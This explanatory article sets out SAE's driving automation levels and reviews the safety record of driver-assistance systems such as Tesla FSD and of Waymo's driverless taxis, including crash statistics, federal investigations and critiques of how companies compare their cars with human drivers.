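# Driver assistance, driverless cars and forecasts of what driverless transport will cost

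## How does driver assistance differ from driverless operation?

Driving automation is hardware and software that continuously does part or all of the driving on public roads. With driver assistance, which millions of private cars have, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a person at the wheel watches the road and remains the driver. In driverless operation, the system does all the driving within set limits and brings the car to safety by itself, without anyone having to take over. A few thousand taxis work this way, inside mapped areas and under professional operators. A passenger could hardly tell the two apart for miles at a time. But when the software makes a mistake or runs into conditions its makers never planned for, a person has to deal with it in an assisted car, while the system has to do so in a driverless one.

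Much of the saving in forecasts of cheap travel depends on nobody having to watch the road. A taxi firm whose cars still need someone to do so must pay that person. A commuter who has to watch the road can rest her hands and feet but gains no free time, however well the software steers.

Engineers and regulators take much of their vocabulary for driving automation from SAE International, a professional association of aerospace and vehicle engineers. Its standard J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE wrote the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. A successor has been in preparation since August 2023, according to the German standards institute DIN's entry for the project, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving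 automation systems*.

### Three questions

SAE's committee first defined the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking and accelerating, watching for objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. It excludes deciding where and when to go. Almost any car can then be classified by who steers and brakes, who watches the road, and who makes the car safe when something goes wrong.

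Watching a car steer and brake itself is the least useful way to judge its level of automation. The system does both from Level 2 upward, so a car driving along a highway with nobody's hands on the wheel could be at any level from 2 to 5.

Level 2 and Level 3 systems differ in how much of the work of watching the road they do. That work includes noticing something, recognising what it is and responding properly. A Level 2 system does some of this, such as braking for the car in front, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to do the rest. From Level 3 upward, the system does all of it while it is on.

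Level 3 and Level 4 differ in whether a person or the system must make the car safe when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. SAE calls this response the fallback. A person provides it at Level 3, while a Level 4 system must provide it by reaching a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when a clear shoulder is available, but they remain Level 3 because they would need the person on a bridge with no shoulder.

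| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road | Who makes the car safe | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Person and system share | Person | Person | Set conditions |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Person | Person | Set conditions |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, on request | Set conditions |
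| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a skilled person could drive |

SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1. Everyday usage is broader, and here the term means Level 2. The table omits automatic emergency braking because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

### One drive at Levels 2, 3 and 4

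Suppose someone is driving home on a highway at night, and a crew has closed the right-hand lane past a bend. The warning signs have blown over, no map shows the roadworks, and a line of cones cuts across the old lane markings.

A Level 2 system keeps the car in its lane and maintains the gap to the car ahead. If traffic cones block the lane, the system may brake, beep, or follow the painted line into them, so the driver is responsible for spotting them and steering round them. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained why in an interview that SAE International published in 2021, using the example of Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free Level 2 system. She said that Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so it monitors the driver's face with a camera and switches off if the driver stops paying attention. Someone who hits the cones while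 reading a message is still the driver, because neglecting the role does not end it.

At Level 3 the same person may be watching a film. She has to stay awake, fit to drive and in the driver's seat, but she doesn't have to watch the road, so the system has to detect the cones. Suppose the maker designed the system for highways with visible lane lines, a case similar to one SAE describes. If the lines disappear briefly, the system keeps driving by following a digital map or the car ahead. If the gap goes on too long, it sounds an alert, which SAE calls a request to intervene, and keeps driving for at least several seconds so she can put the film away and take the wheel. She then steers past the roadworks.

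An alert to take over is no use if a road worker steps out two seconds ahead of the car. Wendling said that a Level 3 system has to deal with urgent dangers itself before it hands over, and that Germany had already written this into law. If the person in the seat has fallen asleep and doesn't respond, the car may stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. SAE calls this "failure mitigation" and distinguishes it from the fallback, which is that person's job.

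At Level 4, the driver becomes a passenger and can sleep. At roadworks, the system drives past if it can. Otherwise it must reach a safe stop without the passenger's help, for example on the shoulder with the hazard lights on, or in the lane if there is no shoulder. It may first sound an alert suggesting that the passenger drive the rest of the way, but the passenger can ignore it. Level 4 does not require the car to complete the trip, so a car that parked on the shoulder at every set of roadworks would still qualify, though it would be infuriating to use.

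Worse, the system may miss the closure entirely and drive in. At Level 2 this is a failure by the driver as well as the software, because the driver should have been watching the road, but at Levels 3 and 4 only the system had that job. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after more than a dozen such incidents in closed freeway work zones (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026).

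### What a level records

Those taxis were Level 4 before the incidents and stayed Level 4 after them, because the maker assigns the level based on how it meant the driving to be divided between person and vehicle. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could identify a feature's level from the way it drives, and poor performance does not by itself change the level. A feature designed for Level 5 does not become Level 4 just because it meets one road it cannot manage.

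A Level 2 system remains Level 2 however well it performs. Suppose one goes 20,000 miles, more than a year of ordinary driving, between the moments when its owner has to take the wheel. She is still the only one responsible for noticing those moments, and she has probably long since stopped expecting them. Some suppliers market their better systems as "Level 2-plus", a label Wendling rejected: "There are no in-betweens!" She reasoned that if a car does everything but sometimes errs, so that a person must keep watching, the system is not performing the whole driving task, which it must do to qualify as Level 3.

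Under the same rule, a prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits at the wheel, supervises and intervenes. This is sensible for classifying designs but can mislead readers who are judging evidence. A company can truthfully report a million miles in Level 4 test cars even if an employee had the job of preventing a crash during every one of them. Those miles measure the combined performance of the software and the employee, so judging any reported mileage requires knowing who had the duty to intervene.

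Duty here means a role in the driving, which may differ from liability in court. SAE describes the roles it defines as technical, not legal, and J3016 imposes no requirements. Binding rules come from elsewhere. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was formally approved in June 2026. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) covers the mandatory national standard that China released that August.

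### Operating domain

A level also doesn't specify the conditions in which a system works. SAE uses the term operational design domain, or operating domain, for the roads, places, speeds, weather and times of day for which the maker designed the system. This domain can be as small as the enclosed tracks on which airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, with barriers to keep everything else out. A Level 3 system that can handle mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to engineer, despite its lower number. SAE's committee acknowledged that it had combined two independent scales, role and conditions, into one for simplicity. A fair description of any system therefore needs both its level and its domain.

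Only Level 5 requires a car to drive itself anywhere that a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. Božović (2026) puts Waymo's taxis at Level 4 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*. They drive only in areas their operator has chosen. A company may choose those areas for reasons of revenue or risk as well as technical ones, so a gap in a service map is weak evidence that the cars could not drive there.

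Such limits matter more to a private owner than to a taxi firm. The firm can decline a trip that would leave its area, and the customer can travel another way, but people who buy a car expect it to take them wherever they need to go. SAE uses the term "dual-mode vehicle" for a car that either a person or the system could drive for whole trips. In 2021 Wendling said that nobody had designed one and doubted that a version restricted to one mapped area would make business sense.

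### Help from outside the car

A car with nobody in the driver's seat may still have a human driver, who is in an office. Wendling gave the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The car signals a person in the operations centre. If that person watches through the car's cameras and steers it round with a joystick, this is remote driving, and a car that depends on it is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car does the manoeuvre itself, this is remote assistance, and the car is Level 4.

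In SAE's examples of remote assistance, the driving system still does all the steering, braking and watching. In one, a car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over, and an assistant sees on the camera that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another, a car meets unannounced construction, and the assistant supplies a new path round it.

The level depends on whether the car needs a remote driver to become safe. Suppose a Level 4 delivery vehicle develops a fault and parks itself at the roadside. If an employee then drives it back to the yard over a wireless link, it remains Level 4, because the system had already made it safe. SAE's term "driverless operation" also covers a Level 3 car with nobody aboard and a remote person on standby to take over, but here it means Level 4 only.

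The two arrangements also differ in how much labour they need. Someone who must be ready to take over driving within seconds can hardly supervise many moving cars at once, while an assistant who answers occasional questions can probably serve many. A service whose cars needed advice every mile would still count as Level 4, but it would be expensive to run. An assistant could also cause a crash by mistaking a rock for a bag.

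### Four tests for consumer vehicle scale

J3016 classifies designs. It has no measure of how far a technology has spread, or of how well it has proved itself. To judge whether anyone has demonstrated driverless operation at consumer vehicle scale therefore takes a separate definition. The working definition here has four tests, and a car must pass all of them:

1. Nobody, in the car or outside it, is responsible for the driving while the system is on.
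2. Private owners buy the car and choose their own trips.
3. About 100,000 such cars or more are in use.
4. The cars have covered enough miles in this way to allow a comparison of their crashes with those of human drivers.

The wording about responsibility excludes operation with a supervising owner, a safety monitor (an employee aboard whose job is to prevent a crash) or a remote driver, but it allows remote assistance. It leaves out automation levels because a car labelled Level 4 can still have a test driver in it.

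Ownership matters because a fleet operator, unlike a private owner, can choose the streets, keep the sensors clean and call in every car when the weather turns bad or a fault appears. The condition about trips excludes features that automate only a small part of a trip. A car that parks itself in a garage with nobody inside may well be Level 4, but its owner still has to drive it to the garage.

The 100,000 figure is a judgement, and 80,000 would do as well. Americans buy roughly 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so 100,000 is well under one percent of annual sales, or about what one moderately popular model sells. With that many in use, the cars would encounter careless owners, dirty cameras and roads that no engineer thought to test. For comparison, a second Waymo recall, in November 2026, covered 4,488 cars (Hale 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix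 Isn't Ready Yet*).

A larger fleet accumulates driverless miles faster. If each car covers 12,000 miles a year and the system drives half of them, 100,000 cars produce 600 million driverless miles a year. Human drivers in the United States go tens of millions of miles between deaths, so a record of a few million driverless miles would be almost useless for estimating the rate of fatal crashes, though it could help estimate the rate of minor ones.

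Looser definitions give different answers. If a supervising owner is acceptable, carmakers met the definition long ago with millions of cars, but a car that needs a driver doesn't save anyone the time spent driving. If taxi fleets count and a few thousand vehicles are enough, driverless operation also meets the definition. Accepting Level 3 would include a car whose owner can read on the highway but can't sleep, ride home drunk or send the car empty to fetch her daughter. Accepting highway-only Level 4 systems would let her sleep on the highway, but she still couldn't send the car out empty, because someone has to drive the streets at either end. Without a minimum number of cars, a maker could meet the definition by selling a few dozen to enthusiasts.

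The right version depends on the purpose. To find out whether software can drive safely with nobody responsible at the wheel, it makes sense to drop the conditions on ownership and numbers and study the taxis. A forecast in which ordinary households stop driving, or hire out their cars as taxis overnight, needs all four conditions.

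## What is the record of driver assistance in private cars?

The best-known driver assistance system is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which Tesla sells for its cars. The driver enters a destination and watches while the car steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns on city streets and highways. Stumpf reported in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September 2026, 67 percent more than a year earlier. About half of those customers pay $99 a month. The rest bought the software outright, so the figure is closer to the number of people who have FSD than to the number who use it. Three quarters of Tesla's new cars in North America now come with FSD, up from 55 percent a quarter earlier.

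By February 2026 Tesla owners had driven more than 8.2 billion miles with FSD, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. The Netherlands was the first European country to approve it, and Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had followed by July. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, an article for the Chinese company Tencent, adds Croatia, Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and gives totals of more than 100,000 European users and 160 million kilometres (100 million miles). Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), written for investors, footnotes each mention of FSD with "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous."

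General Motors and Ford have been more cautious about where their systems work. GM's Super Cruise (2017) and Ford's BlueCruise (2021) allow hands-free driving only on highways that the companies have mapped. By late 2025 GM's customers had driven about 700 million hands-free miles, and GM said nobody had reported a crash attributed to the system. This is limited evidence of safety, because a crash at Level 2 can nearly always be attributed to the driver instead.

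Most new passenger cars in China have driver assistance. The industry ministry put the share with Level 2 systems above 60 percent in the first seven months of 2025. That year BYD, the largest Chinese carmaker, began putting its "God's Eye" system even in small cars that cost under $10,000. Huawei and XPeng offer systems that handle city streets, as FSD does.

### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla publishes more about crashes than most of its rivals. In February 2026 it reported 830 major collisions over roughly 4.4 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving (FSD) in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 440 years to drive that far. "Major" roughly means that an airbag went off. Tesla counts a crash as an FSD collision if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before.

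The company's executives have used such numbers to make large claims. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and Elon Musk, the chief executive, used a chart to claim 85 percent fewer crashes. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected in a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. The letter, published by Markey's office (2026), draws on a Reuters investigation (2026) and on the work of the safety engineer Philip Koopman.

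Their simplest objection is that Tesla compared different kinds of crashes. For its own cars it counted crashes that set off an airbag, but for the national average it counted crashes after which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category that includes many milder collisions. Federal data have a separate airbag category, so Tesla could have compared like with like.

The age of the cars also affects the comparison. Koopman noted in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the "US average" describes cars more than 12 years old. Newer cars of any make have automatic emergency braking and other features that prevent some crashes and make others less severe, so a new Tesla would do better than that average even with FSD switched off.

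At 65 miles an hour a car covers nearly 500 feet in five seconds, so Tesla's five-second window probably catches most crashes in which the driver takes over just before impact. It misses crashes that take longer to unfold, such as when a driver takes over, brakes hard, loses control and hits something eight seconds later. Tesla counts such a crash as manual driving, which makes FSD look safer by comparison. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds, which errs the other way by including crashes that had nothing to do with the software. Tesla also relies on its cars to send in the data, so it may never count a crash violent enough to destroy the transmitter.

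The mix of roads also skews any single average. Highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a system that owners use mostly on highways will look safe for that reason alone.

Tesla has responded to much of this by publishing more detailed comparisons. It gives a separate rate for manually driven Teslas with active safety features on, which largely accounts for the age of the cars, and it breaks down its North American results by road type. The news site EVwire gives the reductions in major collisions for 2025, over roughly 3 billion kilometres: 44.7 percent on highways, 68.8 percent on arterial roads, 49.6 percent on urban roads and 40.3 percent on local streets. These amount to between 1.7 and 3.2 times fewer major collisions, which would be a valuable improvement but far less than ten times.

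There is less evidence from Europe. Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence page that shares its name with the European Union's route for approving new vehicle technology, lists 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight countries without a collision due to FSD. At the American rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles, the most likely number over that distance is zero, even before allowing for engineers being unusually alert supervisors. Tesla also reports more than 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights and roundabouts, with a pass rate above 99 percent and no safety-critical events. For customers' cars in Europe, EVwire reports that Tesla's claimed safety advantage fell from 5.2 times over 65 million kilometres in July to 4.1 times once the total reached 102 million. The American rate would produce only about a dozen major collisions in 102 million kilometres, so a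 few more or fewer can change the ratio a lot. EVwire says Reuters independently verified the collision counts.

Even with finer categories, the owner still chooses when to use the system. If she switches FSD off in heavy rain, or before a junction that it handles badly, the hardest miles on that road count as manual driving. The people who pay for FSD may also be more or less careful than the average driver, and Tesla's comparisons cannot separate that effect from the software's.

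### Why a supervised mile measures two drivers

A bigger problem is that even if Tesla fixed every one of these comparisons, its record would not show how much of the safety comes from the software and how much from the owners supervising it. Suppose FSD makes a mistake that would set off the airbags once every 53,000 miles, and owners catch 99 out of 100 such mistakes. The result is one major collision per 5.3 million miles, which matches Tesla's record. The result would be the same if FSD made such a mistake every 530,000 miles and owners caught nine out of ten, or if it made one every 5.3 million miles and owners caught none. An owner who slept while the car drove would have a serious crash every four or five years in the first case, but would be as safe as an attentive owner in the third.

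This is a simplification, since the real total includes crashes that other drivers caused. The person supervising the system can also cause a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla in Texas ran into a house and killed a grandmother. Federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, the Associated Press reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

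Buying FSD as a Level 2 product still makes sense if owners crash less with it than without it, and Tesla's figures by road type are some evidence that they do. But the record can't show how the car would perform without a driver supervising it.

### Counting interventions

One way to separate the software's driving from the person's is to count how often the person has to step in. In 2024 the testing firm AMCI drove FSD for more than 1,000 miles in Southern California and recorded over 75 interventions, or about one every 13 miles. In early 2025 the FSD Community Tracker, a volunteer website where owners log their drives, showed fewer than 500 miles per "critical" intervention, meaning one that averted danger or a serious violation. The rates differ largely because the two projects counted different things. For example, a driver who takes over because the car is going too slowly or is in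 the wrong lane for an exit has intervened without preventing a crash.

Both numbers describe software that Tesla has since replaced, and neither came from a sound sample. AMCI tested on a few routes in one region. The volunteers are self-selected, and someone who logs every drive for a website is probably an enthusiast with a recent car, a familiar commute and an existing opinion of Tesla. Each volunteer decides alone what counts as critical. When a new version arrives, the first few thousand logged miles can come from a handful of people, so one lucky week can double the average.

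Even if volunteers logged every takeover, their logs wouldn't show which ones were necessary. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian never learns whether the car would have braked half a second later. Companies testing driverless cars replay such moments in simulation to estimate what would have happened and separate trivial takeovers from serious ones, but a volunteer at home can't. Mistakes that the driver doesn't notice are a worse problem, because they go unrecorded and are the ones that cause crashes.

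According to the senators' letter, former Tesla data labelers, who marked up video from customers' cars to train the software, described cars hitting a concrete wall, failing to avoid a construction zone and nearly striking children. Seven told Reuters that they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. Labelers would have seen many failures because reviewing them was part of the job, so their accounts are good evidence that such failures happen but don't reliably indicate how often.

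### How well people supervise

Experiments suggest that good driver-assistance software is harder to supervise. In a study published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo put 76 people on a test track in cars that followed another vehicle and drove almost perfectly for about half an hour. The vehicle in front then swerved away to reveal a stationary car or a large garbage bag, which the system would not avoid. Twenty-one people (28 percent) drove into the obstacle while looking straight at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits, but many had come to expect that the car would deal with whatever was ahead.

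The test was artificial, because drivers on a track faced no oncoming trucks and the obstacles were soft. But it undercuts the assumption behind most attention monitoring that a driver who looks at the road is supervising. A camera that tracks a driver's eyes can't detect whether she still believes she is responsible for dealing with the next hazard.

Drivers also need time to take over, and that time varies widely. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency. Drivers with nothing else to do took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and those who were reading took between about 3 and 21. People react much faster in an emergency, so these numbers don't mean that a Level 2 driver needs 20 seconds to brake. But they do show that designers can't plan around an average driver,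 because the slowest take so much longer than the rest.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, followed 14 people who drove Teslas on real roads for four weeks with Autopilot, the company's older and simpler system. The cars issued nearly 3,900 attention warnings over some 12,000 miles, about one every three miles. The drivers got quicker at answering the first reminder, so fewer warnings escalated. They may have been paying more attention, or they may only have learned how to stop the warnings.

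The worst case for driver assistance is a sudden obstruction on a fast road. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour (72 mph) under driver assistance on an expressway in Anhui, China, when it came to roadworks that closed its lane. Xiaomi said the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow down, and that the driver took over about a second later. Within a few more seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 kilometres an hour, and three people died. The system had formally met the requirements for Level 2, and had exceeded them by giving a warning.

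### Federal reports and investigations

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while automation is on or shortly after it turns off. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) analyses 2,703 of these records from 2021 to July 2024, covering both Level 2 and driverless cars. Most of the crashes happened in daylight, in clear weather, with the car going straight ahead, and most caused minor injuries or none. Tesla filed more reports than any other company.

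That ranking is weak evidence of how safe Teslas are. Tesla has by far the most ambitious system widely used in America, and its cars report crashes automatically, while a carmaker without that link may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. The order doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have or how far the cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. Tesla also regularly redacts the details of its FSD crashes as confidential, and the senators wrote that no other reporting company does so.

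One of NHTSA's investigations into FSD concerns poor visibility. The agency opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars, a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. FSD relies on cameras, which sun glare, fog or dust can blind. The alleged defect is that the software doesn't detect this and so doesn't warn the driver. NHTSA has tied nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. Tesla's own analysis found that an updated detection system might have affected three of the nine, as Reuters reported in *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

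Nine crashes are very few over billions of miles, though Electrek reports that NHTSA thinks Tesla may be under-reporting them. The mechanism is more worrying, because investigators wrote in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on July 2, that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or even that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency also demanded Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which is needed to calculate crash rates and is missing from the crash reports. It also demanded papers related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had moved to cameras alone in 2021.

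A second investigation, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2.88 million cars and followed reports of Teslas running red lights and driving the wrong way. Reuters counted more than 50 reports of violations. In January 2026 Tesla asked for more time to answer because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand (NHTSA, 2026). Those records came from a keyword search that returned much unrelated material, so 8,313 is not a count of violations. A third inquiry concerns how Tesla reports crashes.

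In January 2025 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance system after two fatal crashes in which electric Mustangs hit stationary vehicles on highways at night. The investigation covers about 129,000 electric Mustangs.

In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into 695,000 Teslas over braking for no apparent reason. It closed the investigation in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Other investigations have led to recalls. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars over how FSD behaved at junctions, and that December it recalled some two million because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla fixed both problems with software updates.

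The most recent death to draw attention was in October 2026, when a Tesla struck and killed a 71-year-old pedestrian crossing Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California, at about 2:35 in the morning. The 26-year-old driver said that FSD was on. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that the car was going about 70 miles an hour and that it braked and steered left before the impact. A second vehicle then hit the pedestrian and drove off. The police had not yet extracted the car's data, so the claim that FSD was on depends on the driver's word. Many alert drivers would also have hit someone walking across a dark freeway. If FSD was on, the crash will count as an FSD collision, and the data may show whether the driver had time to react.

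### Level 3 cars

A few carmakers have trusted their systems enough to let drivers stop watching the road. Honda was first, leasing 100 such cars in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later brought it to California and Nevada. Drivers had about ten seconds to take over when Drive Pilot alerted them.

In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only in conditions typical of a traffic jam, behind another car at up to 40 miles an hour, and only on mapped freeways in daylight and clear weather. Mercedes raised the system's top speed in Germany to 95 kilometres an hour (59 mph) in 2025, which was still slow for an autobahn. In January 2026 the German press reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, its flagship sedan, because demand was weak and the system was expensive to build.

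In December 2025 Chinese regulators issued their first Level 3 permits, to one model each from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand. The permits covered set roads in Chongqing, at up to 50 kilometres an hour, and in Beijing, at up to 80. Fleet companies, rather than private owners, were to run the cars.

Mercedes had difficulty selling Drive Pilot, which in the United States cost about $2,500 a year and let drivers look away from the road in slow traffic. Tesla's FSD costs $1,188 a year when paid monthly and drives nearly everywhere, but the driver has to keep watching. Far more people have paid for FSD.

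## What is the record of driverless taxi fleets?

Mercedes let drivers take their eyes off the road but still needed them in the seat. Taxi companies have removed the driver, and limit the risk by choosing which streets their cars use and when. The largest in America is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

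### Waymo's size

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using part of a $5 billion loan. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) attributes the plan to unnamed people familiar with it and gives an interim target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The recall in November covered 4,488 cars, so unless it left out a large part of the fleet, Waymo was still far from 8,000 then.

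More than half of the cars operate in the San Francisco area and Los Angeles. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, around 100 each in Nashville and Dallas, and about 50 in Houston. Service opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing the total to 14 cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Other counts range from 13 to 15.

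Waymo gives more than half a million paid rides a week. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, including at least 90 million in the first half of that year.

The most detailed public figures come from California, whose Public Utilities Commission makes taxi operators file quarterly reports. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the filing for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50 percent more than a year earlier. Rides had fallen to about 288,000 a week in July and August, when Waymo's cars were mostly off the freeways, and the quarter's total was 3 percent below the previous quarter's.

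Over those three months Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California, nearly half of them with no rider aboard, and reported 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles. In the previous quarter it had reported 291 collisions over fewer miles.

Waymo's California rate of 6.0 crashes per million miles is not directly comparable with the rate for human drivers, who have about four police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities. California counts any contact, however light, while people rarely call the police about a scraped bumper. In 41 percent of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reports to federal regulators, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as one mile an hour. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read Waymo's crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 18 percent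 of the crashes to the police. Applying that share to the California rate gives about 1.1 crashes per million miles. This estimate is rough, because the reports came from other years and followed different rules, but it is fairer than 6.0 to compare with the human rate.

### Matching the human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers and updates it as its cars cover more miles. Its researchers use police crash records and traffic counts from the counties where the cars operate, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.

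Next, Waymo's researchers adjust for location, because a city's average includes quiet suburbs where a taxi seldom goes. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. The city average is then 2.8. If Waymo does 70 percent of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix of miles would crash 4.8 times per million, and that is the rate to compare with Waymo's. The researchers do this calculation with many small squares on a map, weighting the human crash rate in each by the miles Waymo's cars drive there.

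Federal researchers estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It makes no such correction for crashes that set off an airbag or cause a serious injury, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. Waymo counts every crash in which something hit its car, whoever was at fault.

Waymo's results through June 2026 imply the following numbers of crashes over 271.3 million miles. The last column allows for chance in Waymo's own count, but not for errors in the human benchmark.

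| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The improvement is largest where a careful driver can do most to prevent a crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93. The improvement is smaller for rear-end crashes, because good driving gives less protection when the driver behind fails to brake. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end crashes that caused an injury, against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of their injury crashes.

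### Checks from outside the company

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS. They collected federal crash reports for all driverless developers from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They read the written account of each and discarded those that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or involved a car that a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and counted "maybe" as yes.

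Sixty-four of the crashes that passed this test involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, or 68 percent fewer (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 75). Crashes that injured someone were 81 percent less common, and Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often.

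Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo's cars were in crashes with cyclists about as often per mile as human drivers were, but there were only three such crashes, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

Insurance claims are a third check, and they take some account of fault because other people claim against a driver's insurer when they hold that driver responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes a study of 25.3 million driverless miles that the reinsurance company Swiss Re worked on with Waymo. Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. At the rates for human drivers, there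 would have been about 75 property damage claims and 25 bodily injury claims.

Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have better safety equipment than the average car on the road. Waymo (2024) reported that its cars had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than this group. The injury figure is based on only two Waymo claims, so the true reduction could be around 70 percent.

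### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Much of the evidence in all three studies comes from Waymo, which supplies its own mileage and writes the accounts of its crashes. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) tested how much such accounts can affect the results by having a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, separately recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven. Jang covered all operators, not just Waymo. A human reader of the same accounts could make the same mistake.

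Federal rules require Waymo to report crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, and regulators can act if it leaves any out. Waymo also publishes a list of the crashes it counted and the miles its cars drove in each area, so anyone can recalculate its crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that no other driverless company publishes its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the other companies' cars crash.

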